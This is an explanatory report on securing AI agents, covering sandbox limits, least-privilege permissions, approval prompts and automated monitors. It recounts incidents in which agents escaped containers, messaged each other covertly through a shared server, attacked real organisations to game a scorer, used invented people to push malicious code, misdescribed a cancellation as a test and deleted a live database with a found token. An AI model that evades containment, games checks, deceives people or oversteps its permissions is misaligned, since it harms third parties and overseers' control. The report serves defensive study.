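Nobody can fully prove that a real system meets the condition. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so a proof would have to show that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the gaps either, because ordinary users have no reason to try improper routes, but an agent whose task is blocked may try many of them.

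Some gaps matter more than others. A finance department has little reason to worry about an agent that signals through changes in processor speed if the same agent can send email to anyone. Lampson suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might limit the capacity of the covert channels rather than try to close them.

### Four limits of a sandbox

A sandboxed agent may still cause harm for several reasons, which call for largely different remedies. The sandbox may have a flaw, someone may have misconfigured it, the company may have left a vulnerable service within the agent's reach, or the agent may have been allowed to take the harmful action.

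A flaw in the barrier is a mistake in the kernel or the virtual machine software that lets code out. *What went wrong*, a CNN report (Gold, 2026), mentions a test in which Anthropic told a model to break out of its sandbox. The model succeeded and then emailed an Anthropic researcher, which it was not supposed to be able to do. Researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford also found that models can escape from containers in a benchmark, although the researchers had planted the weaknesses themselves. A company can install updates promptly and choose a stronger type of sandbox, but it cannot repair a flaw that nobody has discovered.

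A working sandbox can still fail to contain an agent if someone has configured it badly. For example, an engineer might open network access for an afternoon's test and forget to close it. Checking the settings would help here, but a stronger type of sandbox would not.

Companies also let agents reach some services they need for their work. The invoice agent might send scanned invoices to a server that turns them into text. If that server has its own internet connection and a flaw that lets the agent control it, the agent can reach the internet without breaking out of the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* reduces one part of this risk by keering real passwords outside the virtual machine. The agent has only a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real password in requests to approved addresses. This keeps the agent from stealing the password, but the agent can still use the service.

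An agent can cause harm through allowed actions even when the sandbox works as the company intended. When the agent paid $9,600 for eighty chairs and only forty had arrived, the payment request could have travelled over an approved connection to the payment system, and even a perfect sandbox would have let it through. Lampson set aside a similar problem, that a borrowed program may do its job badly, because he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He noted that the customer would at least see the wrong results, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

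### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face incident in containers without direct internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal server that supplied public software packages. OpenAI gives the following sequence of events in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another on the package server |
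| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team notices both the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator rights on the server |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test. The on-call team advises that the run does not need to stop, and it continues |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the server unavailable. Staff discover the break-in, take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
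| 7 July | The hacking tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through another flaw in the server and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems leads staff to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

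The agents left their first notes on the package server using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them, so they did not have to break into anything. Other agents could read these notes. Each agent had its own container, but the server connected them all. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that shared mechanisms could create this kind of path.

The connection had large effects by July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the systems behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

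On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that housed its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls still worked after the sandbox failed, and they blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package server, which the controls didn't block because agents needed to reach it.

OpenAI could have stopped the sequence earlier. The staff who responded on 27 June found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began two weeks later. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials and blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about, but the agents could still contact the rebuilt server. The agents were back on the internet within about a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand at the time how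 significant the communication between agents was.

From 20 July, OpenAI required micro-VMs for these research workloads, initially blocked all their outgoing connections and removed the package server from the environment. Micro-VMs alone would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent inside one with access to the same server could have got out the same way. They might have helped on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from a container onto the host machine.

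### Open internet access at AISI

In the same month, AISI had an incident in which the barrier held. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the providers' filters against dangerous hacking.

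In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour.

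Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference is weaker evidence about the two models than it would be if the runs were independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI is now adding finer network controls to this type of test and will require a reason for granting internet access. A list of approved sites might not have stopped the agent, because the software project was on GitHub, which could easily have been on the list since many developers get their tools there. A proxy that allowed downloads from GitHub but blocked posting to it would have stopped the agent from submitting the code there, but it would also stop an agent whose job is to submit code.

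### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that the company began after OpenAI disclosed its incident. In six of the runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

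The false statement probably made the damage more likely, because the models at first mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company behind the website and reached a database with several hundred rows of its live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

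Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models' alignment. The open connection supports this view, but the behaviour of Opus 4.7 fits it less well. In four runs, the model attacked the same company, eventually recognised in its chain of thought that the system was real, and continued. In two of them, it continued after reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.

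Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed is about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. But every AISI agent had internet access, while many of the Anthropic runs probably had no open connection. The gap is therefore weak evidence about which company's models or tests were safer.

The wrong setting also went unnoticed for months. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic identified them on 24 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. A company can check for this kind of mistake with a short script that runs inside the sandbox before the agent starts, tries to contact an outside address, and stops the run if it gets an answer.

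### Relevance to ordinary companies

All three organisations were testing hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards turned off. An agent that processes invoices has an easier job and isn't told to break into anything. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

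Some features of the incidents are closer to business use. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that tried and failed to get online through the package server on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet. Many companies also have internal servers that supply software to their programmers, and few are likely to have more security staff watching those servers than OpenAI does.

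OpenAI found that its production harness and standing instructions can cut break-ins more than 100-fold, which suggests that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. It reported this result separately for ChatGPT's harness and for Codex's. The Codex comparison was with the shorter, more generic instructions that OpenAI uses when it evaluates research models.

OpenAI does not give the rates behind this ratio, which makes it hard to apply. A 100-fold reduction from 20 percent would leave one break-in in 500 runs, while the same reduction from 1 percent would leave one in 10,000. OpenAI also says only that the propensity "can drop" by this much, so the reduction may be smaller with other models or settings.

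The figure comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in it because it sells the products whose harness did well. OpenAI's report also contains much that embarrasses the company, so it probably did not invent the figure, but it could more easily have made the mistake of choosing the most favourable comparison. The independent investigation does not confirm the figure, because Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

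Other tests make a large effect plausible. Clearer instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks about 30-fold in AISI's test. But in OpenAI's workplace tests, a confirmation policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions only about fivefold, so the benefit of better instructions for an agent doing office work could be closer to fivefold than 100-fold.

A harness that discourages escape attempts and a sandbox that blocks them can reinforce each other. Suppose the harness makes attempts 100 times rarer, so that an agent tries to escape in one run in 1,000, and the sandbox stops 99 attempts in 100. A company with 500,000 runs a year would then expect five escapes a year. With the same sandbox but without the harness's effect, it would expect 500.

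This calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of failing, whatever happened before. The agents in OpenAI's tests shared what they learned, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others. A sandbox that stopped the first 99 attempts might stop very few after an agent had posted a working method where others could read it. Agents that cannot exchange messages or leave files for later runs would each have to find the method on their own.

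### What isolation costs

Isolation slows agents, but for most office work the delay is small compared with the model's response time. *Caging the Agents* reports that gVisor adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model needs 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. The overhead is larger for reading through files, at 20 to 40 percent. Abdollahi and colleagues measured a loss of less than 15 percent for file operations and small network messages, but network capacity fell by half or more. They expect this to have a limited effect on typical agent tasks.

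The delay matters more when an agent runs many short programs. If a micro-VM takes 200 milliseconds to start, a 50-millisecond program takes five times as long overall. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox built on existing Linux features, aims to start in under 10 milliseconds for this reason. The paper also notes that some tools for building software depend on fine details of the kernel, which can cause compatibility problems with gVisor.

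Losing access to outside systems is usually a bigger problem than losing speed. An invoice agent without a network connection could read a PDF but could not open a supplier's online portal, look up an exchange rate or make a payment. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that stricter isolation of AI tests might require companies to fly engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there. A laboratory might accept that for a dangerous experiment, but a finance department could not work that way every day.

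Strict isolation can also create obstacles that lead agents to look for a way out. For the spreadsheet task in May, OpenAI could have copied the linked files into the sandbox beforehand, or given the agent an accepted way to report that it could not open them. A company that tightens its sandbox should therefore check that the agent can still finish its work there.

Inconvenience may be one reason people do without sandboxes. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, reports anecdotal evidence that most users of such agents run them without a sandbox.

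A company can recover some of the lost usefulness by letting the agent work freely on copies. *Sandlock* is designed to hold back an agent's file changes so that someone can preview them, then keep or discard them. An invoice agent could write its proposed payments to a file, and a separate program or a clerk could check the file before any money moved. If the company wants the agent to pay suppliers directly, the sandbox has to let the payment requests through, and the payment system has to accept or reject each one.

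## Permissions in the systems where the agent works

An agent can pay the wrong person without leaving its sandbox, because the payment system accepts requests from a valid account. Only the agent's permissions in that system can stop the payment.

In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, meaning that an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task. In a containment failure, the agent defeats a security control to get more access. Bhushan, who designs authorisation systems for companies, counts AISI's July incident as an authority failure and the attack on Hugging Face as a containment failure. A stronger sandbox can help prevent containment failures, but addressing authority failures requires narrower permissions.

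### The path of one payment

Suppose the invoice agent has matched the furniture supplier's invoice for forty chairs and requests a payment of $4,800. Before paying, the payment system has to identify the account making the request, determine what that account is allowed to do and check the request against its own rules. Each of these steps can fail, and so can the payment itself.

The agent's harness identifies itself to the payment system by sending a credential, such as a key or token, which is a string of characters that the system recognises. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a fixed key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. People often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs. Identification also fails if a clerk lends the agent her login. The payment system then records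 that she paid the invoice, and nobody can tell from its log whether she or the agent did.

The payment system also needs a record of what the account may do, and on whose behalf. The finance manager may have the right to approve $50,000, but she has delegated only payments of up to $10,000 for matched invoices. Bhushan points out that this information can get lost as a request passes from a person through an application, an agent and a tool to the system that acts on it. He argues that authority should narrow at each step. For example, if the invoice agent hands electricity bills to a second agent, it might give that agent permission to pay one electricity company up to $1,000. With a copy of the invoice agent's token, the second agent can pay any supplier.

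The payment system then checks the request. A weak check might confirm that the agent is allowed to make payments but not that it is allowed to pay this supplier this amount. The system might also rely on the result of an earlier check. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical customer support agent whose authority the system checks only at start-up. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's components can then reach sensitive account functions that should need a fresh check each time.

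Finally, the system sends the money. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the agent may try again and pay twice, unless the system detects the repeated invoice number. Many bank transfers are also hard to reverse, so an error at this stage may be permanent.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access it needs for its job. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among their design principles in 1975. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply it to agents by limiting access to the exact resources, operations and times that each task requires. An invoice agent might be able to make payments from one bank account but not edit supplier records, and lose its access when the day's invoices are finished.

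Short-lived credentials enforce the time limit. A thief can use a stolen one-year key until it expires or somebody notices the theft, but a 15-minute token for 15 minutes at most, unless the thief can also obtain new ones. An agent can still misuse its own token while it is valid, so limits on what the token allows are still necessary.

Least privilege also requires a separate identity for each agent. NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating them. The company can then see in the log that the invoice agent paid a bill on the finance manager's authority. If something goes wrong, the company can suspend that agent without locking out the manager or stopping other agents.

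The standards for this are unfinished. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and what counts as strong authentication for an agent. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, points out in a paper quoted in Biometric Update's *With the US all in on AI* that an agent can alternate between acting independently and acting for a user. The invoice agent might pay regular bills overnight on its own authority, then look up a contract for a junior clerk in the morning. If it uses its own permissions for both jobs, the clerk may see contracts she has no right to open.

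### Why an employee's role can be too broad

Business systems usually group permissions into roles. The role of accounts-payable clerk might include paying invoices, correcting supplier records and cancelling orders, since a clerk occasionally does all of these. The company can tolerate such broad permissions because the clerk rarely uses most of them, knows roughly when each is appropriate and could lose her job for abusing them.

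An agent with the same role as a clerk can do much more damage before anyone notices. A clerk who spends five minutes on each payment can make 96 wrong payments in an eight-hour day, while an agent that takes ten seconds and runs around the clock can make 8,640 a day. NIST warns that agents may try many routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected them to need. For example, an agent whose payment has failed could try changing the supplier's record, using a permission the clerk might need only twice a month.

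Many companies try to narrow a broad role by writing instructions in the agent's prompt, such as "never change bank details". This can help, but the business system will still accept the change if the model requests it. In OpenAI's workplace tests, a written confirmation policy reduced unauthorised transactions but did not eliminate them. If the agent's account has no right to change bank details, the change fails whatever the model generates, as long as the agent cannot use another account.

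### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy explained the problem with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could choose the file where it saved debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the folder where it kept usage statistics, which held the company's billing records too. A customer named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

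The customer could not have overwritten the file directly, but the operating system let the compiler do it because the compiler had the right to write there. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and its own permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using for each file.

An agent is in a similar position whenever it takes requests from people who have fewer rights than it does. In another hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. A prompt injection that changes a supplier's bank details works the same way, because the fraudster has no right to edit the company's records but the agent does.

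Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file could not direct the output there. The compiler would have a separate capability for its statistics.

A company can apply the same idea to payments. The payment tool can accept only an order number and an amount, while the payment system looks up the supplier's bank account itself. The agent then cannot name an account, so it cannot use false bank details from an invoice. The payment system can also refuse to pay for more goods than the warehouse has recorded. In the case of the eighty chairs, it would have rejected the request for $9,600 and allowed at most $4,800, for forty chairs at $120 each. This limit works only if the agent has no permission to create delivery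 records.

### Penetration tests of two agent products

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two such tests that the IBM Research team carried out in 2025 on commercial agent products. The products were an assistant that finds and fixes software bugs and a platform on which users build their own agents.

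The bug-fixing assistant was a confused deputy. Someone with permission only to read a project's code and report problems could make the assistant run commands on the servers that hosted it. From there, the testers could reach internal storage that held copies of other projects' code. On the agent-building platform, users could also run system commands, and the environment still had access to sensitive resources on the host. In both products, the environment had more access than the agent's task required.

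The developers of the bug-fixing assistant had relied partly on consent. They told the testers that a user who asks the assistant to review a problem is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But users could not see everything that would influence the assistant, so they could not know what they were consenting to. The developers had also checked the text of the assistant's commands against lists of permitted and banned patterns, but the testers got past this filter too. A payment system can use a more reliable check, because the payee and the amount are separate fields with only a few acceptable values.

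Eykholt and colleagues tested only two products, so their results cannot show how common these weaknesses are. The results do show that internal reviews before release can miss them. The team that built the bug-fixing assistant had assumed the existing cloud servers were secure enough because they already hosted ordinary applications. Those applications offered a fixed set of functions, whereas an agent can write and run new code in response to what it reads.

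### The Melbourne gym booking

In August 2026, ABC News reported that an Australian man's AI assistant had exploited a missing check in a gym's booking system. The man, identified only as Andrew, was using OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent booked him into classes months beyond the system's normal limit. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up.

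Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list. The agent told Andrew, "So, you've moved from #4 to #3 already," and described the cancellation as a test. When he asked it to put the other person back, it could not.

ITWeb, which places the case in Melbourne, explains that the software checked whether a customer could make a reservation or join a waiting list, but not whether the reservation a customer was cancelling was their own. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the website also showed members a limit on advance bookings that the underlying system did not enforce. The limit had deterred people who used the website as intended, much as a rule in a prompt may deter an agent most of the time.

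The story rests largely on Andrew's account and his agent's messages, and an agent's report of its own actions can be wrong. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age reports that this led many readers to doubt him. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice the day after the report, but its notice summarises the news story and gives no sign of a separate investigation.

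If the account is accurate, narrower permissions would have helped on both sides. The gym's software could have checked that the account requesting a cancellation matched the name on the reservation. Andrew could have given his agent a tool that could only make bookings, and no other way to contact the gym's system. Companies that run online services also have to expect visits from agents they did not deploy. The Australian Signals Directorate warns them that agents may find and exploit flaws like the gym's quickly and on a large scale.

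### The PocketOS database

The deletion of PocketOS's database is better documented, because both the company and its cloud provider have described it. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. A coding agent made by Cursor and running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it deleted the live database. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of his customers could not operate without the software.

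The cloud provider, Railway, gave its side in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which does not name the customer. The agent found a Railway token stored on the user's computer and used it to request the deletion. The token was valid, so Railway's system processed the request as it would have for any other program with that token.

Two features of Railway's system made this worse. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access. The system also deleted the data immediately, whereas a person deleting it from Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

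Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported at first that the backups were gone too, but Railway had other copies and restored the data within days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software.

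Either a narrower token or the delay would probably have prevented the crisis, whatever led the agent to delete the data. The case also shows that restricting an agent's own account is not enough if it can find somebody else's credentials. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which stores no tokens on the user's computer and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". Railway is promoting its own product, and the claim is too strong because an agent can misuse a tool it has permission to use.

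### Permissions for the accounts-payable agent

The invoice agent needs to read invoices, orders and delivery records, and to request payments. A company could give it an account with these limits:

- It can pay only suppliers on an approved list, which staff maintain from a different account.
- It can pay up to $10,000 at a time and $60,000 a day.
- It cannot change bank details, create orders or delivery records, or raise its own limits.
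- Each payment waits one day before the money leaves, and a clerk can cancel it during that time.

The payment system or the bank has to enforce these limits. The daily limit should also apply to all the company's payment agents combined. Otherwise, five agents with a limit of $60,000 each could spend $300,000 a day.

Suppose the company keeps $2 million in its payment account and normally pays suppliers about $40,000 a day. Without limits, the agent could lose all of it in one payment. A limit of $10,000 per payment hardly helps on its own, since the agent could empty the account with 200 payments, which would take about 33 minutes at ten seconds each. A daily limit of $60,000 would still cover normal payments, and the most the agent could lose in a day would be 3 percent of the account.

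| Limits in force | Greatest loss in one day |
|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 |
| $10,000 per payment | $2,000,000 |
| $10,000 per payment and $60,000 per day | $60,000 |
| The same limits and a one-day delay, with the fault found and payments cancelled in time | $0 |

The list of approved suppliers does not change these maximums, but it limits who can receive the money. A known supplier that receives $6,000 too much will probably return it or deduct it from the next bill. A fraudster would keep it, but would first have to get onto the list or take over a supplier already on it.

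The delay matters most when a fault lasts several days. If the daily limit is L, each payment waits d days and someone discovers the fault t days after it begins, the company can lose at most L × (t − d), or nothing if t is less than d. With a limit of $60,000 and no delay, a fault that goes unnoticed for three days can cost $180,000. A one-day delay reduces this to $120,000, because the clerk can still cancel the last day's payments. Many invoices allow 30 days for payment, so waiting one more day usually costs the company nothing.

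### Usefulness and workarounds

One objection to narrow permissions is that they make agents useless. If half of a company's invoices are over the limit or come from new suppliers, clerks still have to process that half themselves. To save time, a clerk might lend the agent her own login, which would remove both the limits and the record of who did what. NIST notes that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get it working, and that people using agents privately will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure method is also easy. The PocketOS token is an example of convenience leading to too much access.

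Hardy had the same problem long before AI agents existed. Each restriction his team added on which files a program could open broke other legitimate programs, and each exception created security problems. The rule eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". A company that writes a special rule for every unusual supplier could likewise end up with permissions that nobody understands. Hardy found that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than those they replaced, because one mechanism replaced many special rules. He did not conclude that the restrictions should be looser.

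The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, widening their access as evidence accumulates and reducing it after failures. The invoice agent might start by drafting payments for a clerk, then pay 20 familiar suppliers up to $1,000, and later pay all approved suppliers up to $10,000.

Even with a low payment limit, an agent can be useful in the early phases if most invoices are small. Suppose invoices under $1,000 make up 70 percent of all invoices but only 10 percent of the spending. A $1,000 limit would then let the agent handle most of the invoices but at most a tenth of the money. A good record on small invoices is weak evidence that the agent can handle large ones, which may involve longer contracts and partial deliveries. Before raising the limit, the company could have the agent draft payments for larger invoices and count how many the clerk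 has to correct.

The agencies go further and recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Giving an agent the power to empty a $2 million account clearly doesn't qualify. Letting it pay known suppliers small sums, with a day to cancel each payment, is easier to defend as low-risk, since the agencies tell organisations to judge an agent's actions by their likelihood, impact and reversibility.

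## Human approval, automated monitoring and stopping an agent

Even with narrow permissions, the invoice agent can make a payment it shouldn't, such as one for a disputed invoice. A clerk could approve each payment beforehand, or software could review what the agent does. If these checks fail, someone has to stop the agent and repair the damage.

### Approval by a person

An approval prompt usually shows the agent's next action but not the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look normal, so a reviewer would have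 to trace the file's contents to see the problem.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on harmful requests. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0 percent of the harmful requests and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. When the prompt also included the exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log, they approved 32.5 percent and took 39 seconds. When the same facts were organised around the consequence of the action, they approved 24.2 percent and took 33 seconds, though the difference in harmful approvals between these last two versions could be due to chance. Better prompts probably help, but people using the best one still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

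Reviewers can miss problems even when a prompt shows them. Their attention can fade as requests accumulate (approval fatigue), and they may tend to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough (automation bias). Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased people's overreliance on AI advice unless the explanations made the advice easier to verify. In another study they cite, a display that helped people find errors in agents' logs faster also made them more confident when they were wrong.

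Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93 percent of its permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Most commands are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do read some requests, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

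In a more informative experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline but not why so many testers approved the command early on. Automation bias might explain that, or the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it used the result to justify replacing the prompts with its own software.

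Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40 percent of the overreaching actions.

| Study | Harmful or excessive requests shown | Share that people approved |
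|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 7 of 18 | about 40% |
| Anthropic, planted command | 1 per session | 86.4% |

The tasks and participants differed, so the table can't show that people miss more when harmful requests are rare. But a clerk who sees one bad payment in several thousand has even less reason to expect a harmful request than Anthropic's testers did.

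Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. These participants let through about 60 percent of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. They then approved most of the excessive requests.

### How oversight changes with experience

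Many people stop approving actions one at a time. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on an Anthropic study. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

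Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that experienced users catch more harmful actions. They may also be giving the agent different work.

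Agents get some of their freedom from settings that users change to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review were a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and file systems. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of those reports, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not its effects.

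### Automated review of each action

By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In this mode, a classifier model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked replaces most approval prompts.

Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the current project without a check by the classifier. For most other actions, the classifier first runs a fast check that is set to block the action if there is doubt. A slower second check reconsiders only the actions that the first one flagged.

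In the design Anthropic described, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval for an action. It also does not receive the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's text. As a result, it cannot tell whether the agent found an order number in the company's records or made it up.

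Its published error rates vary enormously with the test.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | not reported |
| 52 real cases in which Claude Code went too far | 17% | 0.4%, from 10,000 ordinary actions |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not reported |
| 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

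Anthropic ran the first three tests. The second had only 52 cases, so its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The last test comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study of tasks in which the user's aim was clear but it was uncertain which items the agent could change or how much damage it could do. Its figures are from BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Some of the misses were file edits that the classifier doesn't check, but the miss rate was still 70.3 percent for the kinds of action it is meant to check.

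Unclear instructions also led to errors in Anthropic's own tests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. If a finance manager tells the invoice agent to "clear the backlog", a classifier could wrongly conclude that this includes a disputed invoice. A company can reduce this risk by stating which invoices the instruction covers.

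### People and software compared

In the tester study, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Auto mode missed 116, so having the testers review everything it allowed would have caught only about 5 percent of its misses. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the commands.

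Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap, and a model graded the harm.

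Yan's results are less favourable to automated review. The automated reviewer in that study let through about 46 percent of the overreach, slightly more than people who were asked to approve each action. The study used a different reviewer and everyday tasks such as email and purchases, which may be closer to office work than coding is.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is compatible with the tester study, because a person with time to investigate a few important decisions may do much better than one who has already clicked through 50 prompts.

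### Reviewing effects as well as commands

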